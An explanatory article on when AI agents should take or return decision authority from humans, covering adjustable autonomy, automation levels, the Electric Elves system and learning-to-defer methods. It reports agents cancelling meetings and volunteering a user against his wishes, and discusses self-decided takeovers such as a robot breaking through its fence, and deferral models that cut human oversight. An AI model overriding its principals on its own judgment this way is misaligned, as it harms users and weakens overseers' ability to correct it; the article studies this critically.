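# When an AI agent should take or hand back decision authority in teams with humans

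## What decision authority is, and what it means to take it or hand it back

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a decision and have the rest of the team act on it. When people and AI agents work as a team, one member must hold that right for each decision. Since the 1970s, engineers have worked on whether it should stay with one member or move between people and machines during a task, first in aircraft cockpits, later in cars and robots, and now in software agents that carry out long tasks for a user. This work goes by several names. Adjustable autonomy is the design of agents that change how much they decide alone as the situation changes. Mixed-initiative control lets either the human or the machine start such a change.

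In a hypothetical warehouse, Dana supervises the night shift from a desk with camera screens. She orders a transport robot to carry four drums of solvent down aisle 7, the shortest way to the loading dock. Halfway along, the robot's thermal sensor detects that a battery rack behind the shelving has reached 90 degrees and is getting hotter. Dana's cameras don't cover the rack, and she is on the phone about a late lorry. A second robot is following with more drums.

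Dana is in charge of routing traffic in the aisle, but the robot has the temperature reading that matters. The robot could report the reading and wait, or it could start routing traffic itself and give the job back once the rack has cooled. A transfer of control is any change in who holds a decision, in either direction. Taking the routing from Dana is a takeover, and returning it to her is handing back. The robot defers to Dana if it leaves the choice with her because it expects her to choose better. It escalates if it follows a standing order to send any reading above 80 degrees to the site's fire officer. While nobody decides, the reading sits on an unwatched screen and the rack gets hotter. The wait cost is what the team loses while a decision remains unmade.

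### Ability, authority, responsibility and control

People often treat ability, authority, responsibility and control as the same thing, but in aisle 7 they are divided between Dana and the robot. Ability is having the means to perceive what is going on, choose well and act on the choice, and the robot has more of it than Dana when it comes to the rack. Dana has the authority. She also has the responsibility, because she will have to answer for the drums if they catch fire. Control is actual influence over events, and the robot has plenty of it because it is turning the wheels.

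*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that a machine's outputs can acquire authority through an organisation's rules without the machine holding authority as a human role-holder does. For example, if a warehouse requires staff to follow a robot's route unless they file a reason not to, the route's authority comes from the people who wrote the rule.

In 2012 Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a condition that ties ability, authority and responsibility together, and Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extend it to human-AI systems in general. Ability should not be smaller than authority, and authority should not be smaller than responsibility:

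responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person can have the final word on a matter they cannot judge or act on. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the examples of a driver who has final authority over a fully autonomous car but has stopped following the road, and a manager who signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates. Both have the formal authority to overrule the machine. Dana is in the same position as long as she knows nothing about the rack.

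A person can be held accountable for a decision they didn't make. Suppose the robots choose every route and Dana only clicks "acknowledge", yet company procedure names her as the person accountable for hazardous loads. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) call such a checkpoint ceremonial in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*. They consider approval substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the decision in practice.

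When authority matches responsibility, it can be easy to miss that neither matches ability. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) consider an accident in which the operator had full authority but too little time to use it, and they doubt that it is wise to blame the operator.

The condition sets upper limits on authority. It gives a reason to think that Dana has too much authority over aisle 7 just now, but the robot's better view does not by itself entitle the robot to that authority. Whether greater competence ever does is a contested moral question. The robot can fix the mismatch by taking the decision away from Dana, or by sending her the thermal image, which will raise her ability to the level of her authority if she looks up from the phone in time.

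### Rank and expertise

Dana's authority is rank-based. It comes with the post of shift supervisor, regardless of who knows most about the case. Expertise-based authority goes to whichever member the team expects to decide the case best. The same person often holds both, since firms tend to promote people who know the work, but sometimes another member has the knowledge a particular case needs.

Expertise in this sense depends on the decision and the moment, so Dana may know the warehouse far better than any robot in it and still be the wrong one to decide about aisle 7 in the next thirty seconds. In *Exploring Capability-Based Control Distributions of Human-Robot Teams Through Capability Deltas*, Mandischer, Usai and colleagues (2024) define capability so that a person who lacks the resources to act does not have it at that moment. These resources include mental capacity and the surroundings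 as well as working limbs. Their example is a driver who could steer around a slowing car with enough time but cannot without it.

Older methods of dividing work by expertise did not consider when each party should do it. A well-known 1951 list, edited by Paul Fitts, gave judgement and improvisation as human strengths and speed and repetition as machine strengths, and designers could use it to assign each function permanently to the better party. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, objects that the better party may not be better on every occasion, because operators tire and come under time pressure. Designers therefore also need to decide when each party should perform a function. Pilots already divide work with automation this way. They usually steer during takeoff, often give both lateral and vertical navigation to the automation in cruise, and may take either one back for the descent.

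Rank can also overstate a person's control over a decision. Zheng and colleagues point out that an actor who controls which options reach the decision-maker shapes the decision without any right of approval. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies a distinction between formal and real authority to firms that adopt AI, based on whether the worker doing the task can act on the AI's output or must pass it to a supervisor who holds the formal right to decide. The same paper cites a result that delegating to an AI system weakens employees' incentive to put effort into their own judgement, so an employer who wants that effort may resist delegation even when the system is more accurate.

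Authority based on expertise is harder to assign than authority based on rank. Everyone on the shift knows who the supervisor is, but someone has to estimate who would decide a particular case best, and in aisle 7 the robot will probably make that estimate. Its accuracy depends largely on the robot's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A robot that reports 90 per cent confidence but is right 60 per cent of the time will take authority over decisions it should have left to others.

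### From advice to takeover

The robot can respond in several ways, which involve taking different amounts of authority. If it advises, it takes almost none, because it only reports the heat and Dana still decides. If it refuses, it takes authority over its own conduct. It won't carry the drums past the rack, but Dana can still send another robot. If it stops all traffic in aisle 7, it takes more authority, because the halt also binds machines and people who had other orders. If it overrides Dana, it cancels or replaces her decision, for example by rerouting the second robot, which she sent through aisle 7, to aisle 9. If it takes over, it makes the current routing decision and later ones itself until it hands the decision back.

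This order ranks actions by how much authority the agent claims, which may not match how much harm they cause. For example, if the drums are already next to the rack, a robot that only refuses to move leaves them there.

Inagaki and Sheridan work out what a machine gives up by staying at the bottom of such a ladder. In their model a car's computer notices that the vehicle ahead is braking hard and that the driver is not. Two judgements have to come out right: that the situation is unsafe (probability *d* when it really is) and that the driver is not acting (probability *b* when that is so). A warning also needs a driver who responds to it in time, with probability *r*. If the two judgements fail independently, the chance of preventing the accident is

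with a warning: *d* × *b* × *r*
with automatic braking: *d* × *b*

With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7, the warning prevents about 66 per cent of such accidents and the braking about 94 per cent. Braking can never prevent fewer of them than warning does. But the computer will sometimes detect danger on a safe road, equally often under either design. A false warning annoys the driver, but a false emergency stop may cause another car to hit this one from behind.

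Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car, where the machine has to block an action instead of supplying one. Soft protection makes the steering wheel harder to turn, but the driver can still override it. Hard protection temporarily ignores the driver's steering. In earlier simulator experiments they describe, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. They conjecture that people are more willing to let a machine do something they failed to do than to let it stop them from doing something they want to do. The simulated computer never misread the road, so the experiments don't show how drivers would feel after it had wrongly blocked them.

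Intelligent disobedience means refusing an instruction in order to prevent harm that the person giving it has not seen. The standard example is a guide dog that will not step into the road when its handler says "forward" and a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps for an artificial agent: know the standing objectives, work out the immediate instruction, infer the plan behind it, check the plan against both, and then mediate, which can mean proposing an alternative, asking, or overriding. Inferring the plan greatly limits how far the agent has to disobey. If a robot works out that Dana chose aisle 7 only as a way to get the drums to the dock, it can propose aisle 9 and leave the rest of her order intact.

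### Takeovers under a rule, and takeovers the agent decides on

Suppose the site manager has written a rule that if a robot measures more than 80 degrees in an aisle, the robots take over routing there until the supervisor clears it. A takeover like this is pre-authorised, meaning that people set the conditions for it beforehand. The robot only has to judge whether the reading exceeds 80. The manager has already judged that this much heat warrants a takeover, and that for the first few minutes a robot will route traffic better than a supervisor who may be on the phone. Without the rule, the robot would have to make all three judgements itself and then act on them against the person in charge.

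Inagaki calls rules of this type critical-event strategies. Under "emergency logic" the automation starts without any human step, and under "executive logic" the machine prepares everything and a human approves the last move. The Aegis naval combat system has both kinds of mode. One automates weapon delivery but leaves the fire button to the operator, and the other defends the ship without an operator, because an operator may not have time to act. Such rules are fairly simple to build, provided the designers define the event properly. They also cover only the events the designers thought of, so if the battery rack leaks gas before it heats up, the 80-degree rule gives the robot no authority.

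The line between the two kinds of takeover blurs if the rule is loose enough. People could set the rule "Take over whenever you expect to do better than the supervisor" beforehand, but it leaves nearly everything to the agent's opinion of itself. The important difference is how much a rule leaves to the agent's judgment.

Mirsky's extreme example of self-decided takeover is a warehouse robot that breaks through the fence around its permitted area to carry explosives away from a fire. The example is persuasive because the reader knows that the fire is real. A robot whose faulty smoke sensor falsely detected a fire would also break through, and the fence is there partly to stop such a robot. Self-decided takeover is therefore in tension with corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept correction, interruption and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

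Someone must also have the right to start a transfer. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls this right invocation authority and notes that it can belong to the human, the computer, or both through mutual suggestion and approval. The principle of human-centred automation reserves it for the human. Inagaki counters that principle with the engineer William Rouse's argument that people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for requesting it, and that a person with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

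One compromise between assigning control by expertise and by rank is to give the human more say than the robot over transfers of control. In the model from *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), expected costs determine when control should move, but a human in control gives it up only by mutual agreement and can take it back without the robot's consent.

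Handing authority back also takes two parties. If the robot hands back aisle 7 through a screen that Dana is not watching, the robot treats her as in charge, she assumes the robot still is, and nobody routes the traffic. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of the same problem in automated driving, when the driver and the vehicle each treat the other as in control.

### Why a level of automation does not settle the matter

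Engineers have long used a scale to describe the division of work between people and machines. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In the simplified version that Inagaki reproduces, the computer offers no help at level 1 and suggests a single course of action at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes in time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the human. By level 10 it ignores the human altogether. The human keeps final authority at levels 1 through 5.

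*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the scale by splitting the work into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each with its own level of automation. The warehouse robot could then have a high level for sensing heat and a low one for choosing routes.

Scales of this kind are still in use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts software agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, uses the same five roles and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

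Each level describes a single arrangement, but the situation in aisle 7 calls for switching between them. At level 5 the robot proposes a new route and waits for Dana's approval, which works well on most nights but badly when she is on the phone. At level 7 it reroutes and then tells her, which suits a real fire but is a nuisance when the heat comes from a steam pipe that Dana knows about and the robot does not. Even for a single task, the best level can depend on what the designer wants. Inagaki reports a simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant, in which level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 the lightest mental load on the operator.

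The newer scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, leaves the same gap. For the collaborator role, in which user and agent pass work back and forth, the paper lists as open questions how the agent should decide what to delegate to the user and how it should respond when the user takes over. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) draws on older work on transfer of control, which weighs the quality of each party's decision against delay and the burden of coordinating. It adds that, for today's agents, such models would also have to account for uncertain tool outcomes, whether an action is reversible, the agent's permissions, and whether the human is available.

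## Decision models for a single transfer: whose decision is better, and what waiting costs

In the simplest models of transfer, either of two parties could make a single decision, and authority goes to the one whose deciding has the higher expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Eric Horvitz applied this approach to LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999).

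When a user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability *p* that the user wants to schedule something. The estimate comes from a text classifier that Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut can then draft an appointment, ask the user whether to draft one, or do nothing. The expected utility of going ahead is

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

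and the other two options have the same form with their own utilities. Suppose that drafting a wanted appointment is worth 1, and so is staying quiet when the user wants nothing. An unwanted appointment is worth 0, silence when the user wanted help is worth 0.2, and a question is worth 0.8 either way because it always interrupts. LookOut should then do nothing if *p* is below 25 per cent, ask between 25 and 80 per cent, and act above 80. If the user is absorbed in other work, an unwanted appointment does more harm and the threshold for acting rises.

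For transfers of control, this gives Horvitz's rule that the agent should hand a decision to the human when the expected utility of doing so, minus the cost of interruption, is higher than that of deciding alone. The agent also has to estimate that cost. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) averages the cost of an alert over the states of attention the user might be in. If a robot thinks Dana is equally likely to be idle (cost 2) or on a call (cost 10), it should put the cost of interrupting her at 6. In the calendar system that *Coordinates* describes, users themselves put a dollar value on different kinds of interruption.

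Horvitz's utilities have no term for a user who doesn't answer. LookOut waits a while, longer if *p* is high, and then its animated character makes an apologetic gesture and disappears. That is good enough for a calendar, because the user can still make the appointment by hand, but in aisle 7 it would leave the drums beside the hot rack.

### The Electric Elves and their first rules

The Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built to handle their own office chores, had a serious problem when users didn't answer its questions. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe the problem, and the model they built in response, in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. Each member of the group had a software agent called Friday, which tracked its user's location and could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer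 its user for presentations. Its hardest regular decision was whether the user would make it to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but waiting for the user's answer delayed everyone else at the meeting.

In the first version, Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen attributes of each situation and what the user wanted done, and it asked whether the user would like it to make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it built two decision trees, one to choose an action and one to choose whether to ask first. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. The team therefore added a time-out, so that Friday decided for itself after five minutes of silence. This version ran round the clock and soon failed in four ways:

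- Tambe's Friday cancelled his meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
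- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

The time-out had stopped the endless waiting, but it gave the decision back to Friday however bad Friday was at making it.

### Adding time to the model

Scerri and colleagues' answer was to plan the whole sequence of transfers in advance. A transfer-of-control strategy is a sequence of two kinds of action: giving the decision to someone, and buying time. H(5)A, for example, gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. In HDA the agent asks the human, buys time with an action D (such as postponing the meeting), and finally decides for itself. The value of a strategy depends on four things:

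- **Decision quality**, EQ(*t*), is the expected value of a decision that a given party makes at time *t*. It covers how likely the party is to be wrong and how much an error would cost.
- **Response probability**, P(*t*), describes how likely the party in control is to answer at time *t*.
- **Wait cost**, W(*t*), is the running total up to time *t*. It never falls, and it stops growing at some deadline.
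- **Time-buying actions** have a fixed price and move the team back along the wait-cost curve. If Friday postpones a meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, the next few minutes cost only what they would have cost a quarter of an hour earlier.

A decision at time *t* is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. If the agent asks the human and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected utility is

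EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(*t*) × [EQ_human(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t* + P(no answer by *T*) × [EQ_agent(*T*) − W(*T*)]

The first part covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the second covers those in which the agent takes the decision back. Horvitz's choice between acting and asking is a special case with only two strategies, A and H, and no wait cost.

Suppose the agent's decision is worth 60 and the human's is worth 100. The human answers at a constant rate of 0.2 per minute, so the average wait is five minutes. The wait cost after *t* minutes is 0.4*t*², which is 10 points after five minutes and 40 after ten. At any moment the agent can compare what a little more waiting would gain with what it would cost. The gain is 0.2 × 40 = 8 points per minute, because an answer improves the decision by 40. The wait cost grows by 0.8*t* points per minute. Waiting therefore pays while

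0.2 × 40 > 0.8*t*

which is true until *t* = 10. The agent should ask, wait ten minutes and then take the decision back.

| When the agent decides | Expected value |
|---|---|
| At once, without asking | 60 |
| After 5 minutes of silence | 80.0 |
| After 10 minutes of silence | 82.7 |
| After 20 minutes of silence | 81.1 |
| Never | 80.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from asking the human, because the human answers within ten minutes about 86 per cent of the time. A five-minute time-out is worth no more here than waiting indefinitely. Taking the decision back is much more valuable as protection against a wrong estimate of the reply rate. If the human has gone home, an agent that decides after ten minutes still gets 60 − 40 = 20 points, while an agent that never takes the decision back keeps losing points until the deadline.

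### When to take back, and when to buy time

Scerri and colleagues prove three general results about strategies. Lemma 1 gives the condition for ending with a take-back. If a strategy leaves the decision with the human, adding a final A improves it exactly when, at some time *t* before the deadline,

∫ P(*t*′) W(*t*′) d*t*′ − W(*t*) > EQ_human(*t*) − EQ_agent(*t*)

where the integral runs from *t* to the deadline, and P(*t*′) has to mean the probability of an answer at *t*′ given that none has come by *t*. The left side is the wait cost the team should still expect if it goes on waiting. The right side is the quality it gives up by settling for the agent's decision.

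In the example, with the deadline far off, the left side is 4*t* + 20, which exceeds 40 after five minutes. From then on, deciding immediately is better than waiting forever, but the agent should still wait until the tenth minute, because deciding then is better than either. The lemma establishes that the strategy should end with a take-back, and the minute-by-minute comparison gives the time.

If the wait cost instead grows at a steady rate, the agent should never hand over a decision and later take it back. Suppose the cost is 4 points per minute. Each minute of waiting gains 8 points and loses 4, in the sixtieth minute as in the first, and the agent can't recover the points it has already lost. Asking and never taking back is worth 100 − 4 × 5 = 80, and a take-back after ten minutes would lower that to 77.3. If the cost were 9 points per minute, the agent should not ask at all. Scerri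 and colleagues rule out take-backs for any wait cost that does not accelerate, provided the chance of an answer stays constant.

The assumption of a constant reply rate matters a lot, because it means that an hour of silence is no evidence that the human has left. In practice, a long silence makes it more likely that Dana is away from her desk, so the robot should lower its estimate of her reply rate. Once the estimate drops below 0.1 per minute, the expected gain from waiting is less than 4 points per minute, and the robot should take the decision back even with a linear cost. Her reply rate would also fall if several agents were questioning her at once, but the model leaves this out because it treats each decision in isolation.

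Lemma 2 concerns buying time. Adding a D action improves a strategy exactly when it saves more in expected wait cost than it costs:

∫ P(*t*′) W(*t*′) d*t*′ − ∫ P(*t*′) W(*t*′ | D) d*t*′ > cost of D

Scerri and colleagues analyzed the case where the cost of waiting rises exponentially. They found that gaining extra time was most useful when the human was neither very likely nor very unlikely to answer. Extra time doesn't help if the human is absent or would answer quickly anyway.

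Lemma 3 shows that the best number of time-buying actions depends on the functions W, P and EQ. For any number *K*, the best strategy contains *K* such actions for some choice of these functions. But a third postponement usually annoys people more than the first, and once a delay has slowed the growth of the wait cost, another delay reduces that cost by less.

These results do not show how often complicated strategies are worth using, so Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with exponentially rising wait costs, and computed the best strategy for each. That strategy contained more than one transfer in 70 per cent of cases. It was mostly best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there if wait costs rose slowly, but to take it back after giving that party a brief chance to decide if they rose fast.

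### How the second version of the Elves worked

The team rebuilt Friday around a Markov decision process, which describes a problem as a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each move. Standard algorithms can then compute a policy, which gives the best action in every state, taking later consequences into account. For each meeting, Friday had about 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location, any reply from the user and how often the meeting had already been moved. It could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting, or announce that the user was or was not coming. The rewards included a large penalty for a wrong cancellation and a penalty for colleagues' time in the meeting room, and they ruled out a fourth delay.

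The researchers also had to estimate average reply times: five minutes if the user was at a workstation, an hour by handheld device, and two days for a question about giving a presentation. With the user in the office and a small meeting coming up, the model's values were 14.8 for Friday acting alone, −277 for leaving the decision with the user for good, and 41.9 for asking and then taking the decision back. When the user was away from the department and had only a passive part in a large meeting, asking first was worth no more than acting alone.

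Ten people used the system from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those delays without being told to. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again. The remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. Some people adapted to the agents by arriving a minute or two early, so that Friday would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

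This is good evidence that an agent can avoid gross mistakes by weighing how much harm an error would do before it takes a decision back, but weaker evidence that the timing was right. The system's developers were among its users, nobody tested the old rules with only a higher penalty for cancellations, and the researchers concede that users' feedback was too subjective to show whether decisions were optimal.

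The planning was also unnecessary for one of Friday's tasks. An auction chose the presenter for research meetings, and an agent decided when to close it. The wait cost and the pattern of bids hardly varied between auctions, so the team could replace the decision process with three lines of code for "wait for the human, then decide". This code closed the auctions at nearly the same times. A fixed time limit works well if the stakes and the reply times stay the same. The early Fridays had used one limit for meetings with very different stakes, from a chat between colleagues to a meeting with the director.

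Users could also overrule the calculation in advance, using a simple tool to forbid or require particular actions or states. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade it to act alone in certain situations, for instance when they were in their office at meeting time and knew they would always answer. Friday then computed the best policy that satisfied the constraints. Ten such constraints, collected from all the users, eliminated 1,180 of the 2,760 states in one version of the problem. They are the reverse of a pre-authorised takeover, because people settle beforehand where the agent may not decide, however confident it is.

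### Learning to defer

The Elves' designers estimated decision quality themselves, whereas in learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a system estimates it from records of past cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the idea as an improvement on classifiers that pass every low-confidence case to someone else. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the rare kind without pigment. If the doctor who would take over such cases is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide them itself, even when its confidence is low.

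The resulting rule sends each case to the party with the lower expected error. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, if all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to defer on case *x* when

P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

The right side is the probability of the most likely label *y*, which is the chance that the best possible classifier would be right. A classifier that is 60 per cent sure should keep a case if the expert would be right only 55 per cent of the time, while one that is 95 per cent sure should hand a case to an expert who would be right 97 per cent of the time. The framework also allows a penalty for consulting the expert, which plays the same role as Horvitz's cost of interruption. But it doesn't account for delay, because it assumes the expert always answers in time.

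To train such a system, developers need past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. They could train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare the two models' confidence on each new case. Mozannar and Sontag show why this can fail when the classifier has limited capacity. In their example, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A classifier limited to a straight boundary, when fitted to both groups, doesn't separate the classes well in either. If it were trained together with the deferral rule, it could leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

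Their method makes "defer" an extra label. A neural network gives a score *s* to each ordinary label and to deferral, with all the scores adding up to 1, and training minimises

loss = −log *s*(correct label) − [expert was right] × log *s*(defer)

The bracket is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise, so a high deferral score lowers the loss only on cases the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that any minimiser of this loss follows the optimal rule. At the minimum, each label's score is its probability divided by 1 + P(expert is right), and the deferral score is P(expert is right) divided by the same number. Choosing the highest score therefore means deferring when the expert is more likely to be right than the most probable label. The proof assumes that the network could learn any function, but a real network trained on limited data will only approximate the rule.

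Madras and colleagues tested their own version on court records, to predict reoffending, and on health records. They simulated the human decision-maker with a second neural network that had access to extra information. In one experiment they flipped 30 per cent of its predictions for one subgroup, such as younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combined systems still beat both the model alone and the simulated decision-maker alone, because they deferred more often on the subgroup where the decision-maker was reliable. Lower average accuracy is therefore no reason to take every decision away from someone. But the simulated decision-maker's errors followed a simple pattern that the system could observe, and people's mistakes may be much harder to predict.

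### When the expert changes

A system trained on one person's decisions learns that person's strengths, so it will misallocate cases if someone else is on duty. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training the system on many experts. When a new expert arrives, the system uses a small set of their past decisions to adjust which cases it defers.

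The size of the set matters in practice because someone has to check every decision in it. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) used as few as 20 labelled examples per expert, with a model filling in the rest. But its experts were synthetic. On the tasks with ten categories, each expert was always right about eight and always wrong about the other two. Twenty decisions show much less about a real person. If someone is right 80 per cent of the time, a sample of 20 gives an estimate of their overall accuracy with a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and learning which cases they are good at would take more decisions.

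The same expert's performance can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The paper makes the expert's part of the deferral rule depend on time. In one of its two designs, the part of the network that decides whether to defer also receives a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right.

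On an image-classification task with simulated experts, whose accuracy curves matched those of three real annotators, the new method was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than standard learning to defer. The gains were similar with the annotators' actual answers, although with 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could have been chance. The new method also beat the standard one on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. The fatigue was exaggerated to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that improvement is a poor guide to what a hospital would see.

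Most of the benefit came from learning how fatigue usually develops. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points in the image task, although feedback mattered more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The system also gets this feedback only on cases it defers, so if it has stopped deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that she has recovered after lunch.

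### Who knows how good each party is?

All these models need estimates of how good the agent's decision and the human's decision would be. If the estimates are right, the rest can be calculated. Scerri and colleagues say that their method finds the best strategy only if the designer has correct models of everyone's decision quality and reply times. They added the user constraints partly because users may know their own abilities better than the designer does.

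In the timed example, the team loses more when the agent overrates its own decisions than when it underrates them by the same amount. Suppose the agent's decisions are worth 60 but it believes they are worth 90. It then expects to gain only 10 points from the human's answer, so it takes the decision back after two and a half minutes and gets an expected value of 73.9 instead of 82.7, a loss of nearly 9 points. If it rates itself at 30 instead, it waits for seventeen and a half minutes and gets 81.5, a loss of about 1 point. If it thinks it is as good as the human, it never asks and gets 60.

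This asymmetry depends on the human answering fairly quickly, because an answer then usually arrives before the overly modest agent has waited too long. If the human rarely answers, the two mistakes do about the same damage. In teams where people do respond, an agent that tends towards overconfidence will do more damage than these models predict when their inputs are correct.

An agent's estimate of how well the human will decide can also be wrong. Friday assumed that any reply from its user was correct, which is reasonable when the question is whether the user will attend a meeting. It would be a bad assumption about Dana, who hasn't seen the temperature reading.

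Scerri and colleagues did test how sensitive Friday's policy was to its settings. Near the values they used, small changes made little difference, but elsewhere a small change could alter the policy dramatically. Some effects were hard to foresee. As the penalty for delaying a meeting rose, Friday asked its user more often and then less often. A low penalty let Friday delay meetings without asking, and a very high one made it clear that Friday shouldn't delay them. The tests varied the penalties and the reply times, but they did not include an agent that systematically overrated its own judgement.

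Learning to defer replaces the designer's guess with data, but only where someone can establish the correct answer. That is possible for X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis, but much harder for a decision like the one in aisle 7, because the team sees only the result of the chosen route, not of the one the other party would have chosen.

The data also depend on the agent's earlier choices. An agent that overrates itself defers less, so it sees fewer of the human's decisions and is less likely to discover its mistake. Mou and colleagues suggest that a system could occasionally defer just to gather feedback, which means accepting some decisions it expects to be worse. They also warn that when a model takes over more cases because it rates the expert as unreliable, it reduces human oversight if the model itself is wrong, and they want the expert to remain able to override it.

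## Models for repeated transfers when human attention is scarce

Models of a single transfer treat each question as the only one the human has to answer. Some people now supervise several AI agents at once, so answering one keeps the others waiting. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) counts how many agents people ran at once in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, during one week in June 2026. About two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time, compared with 10.7 per cent of OpenAI's staff. At some point that week, 28.6 per cent of the staff had five or more running at once.

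In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly work with parallel agents and found that they missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed input. They then gave 16 developers a tool for planning and monitoring the agents. These developers finished 63 per cent more tickets in short coding tasks, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

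### Searching, working or asking

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents that share one human, where each agent lacks one piece of information. In the paper's example, one of a manager's several purchasing agents doesn't know the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it.

In each period the agent can either search the records or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also send the manager a question, keep searching or working while it waits, and withdraw the question if a search succeeds. In each period the manager is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question. A central controller makes all the choices to minimise the total cost, which has four parts: *w* for each period a task is unfinished, *c* for each search, *κ* for notifying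 the manager of a question, and *η* for the manager's time in answering it.

Suppose the records contain the answer with probability *p*, and each search finds it with probability *α* if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, that *k* searches missed it, and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability of *k* failures, whether or not the answer is there. With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of success is 30 per cent on the first search, 21 per cent after one failure and 4 per cent after four.

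For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. One determines when the agent should ask, and the other when it should stop searching while its question is open. With an open question and the human unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

q(*k*) × (*η* + *w*/*a*) > *c*

because a successful search saves the human's time and an expected wait of 1/*a* periods. With *w* = *η* = 1, *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agent should stop after five failures. When it should ask also depends on the notification cost. It should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5 or less, after three failures if *κ* is 8, and after six if *κ* is 60.

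### Why an agent with other work may ask sooner

Other work might seem to make a question less urgent, since the agent has something useful to do in the meantime. But a search uses up a period in which the agent could have worked, whereas the human can answer while the agent works. Suppose that *w*, *κ* and *η* are all 1, *c* is 0.1, the human is available half the time, and a single search settles whether the records hold the answer, which they do with probability 0.5. The model then gives these expected costs:

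| Work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

One unit of work makes asking first the better choice and raises the probability that the human has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses human attention. In this example, the choice changes only if *p* is between 0.42 and 0.525. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings they examined.

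### Why the agents can't be ranked one by one

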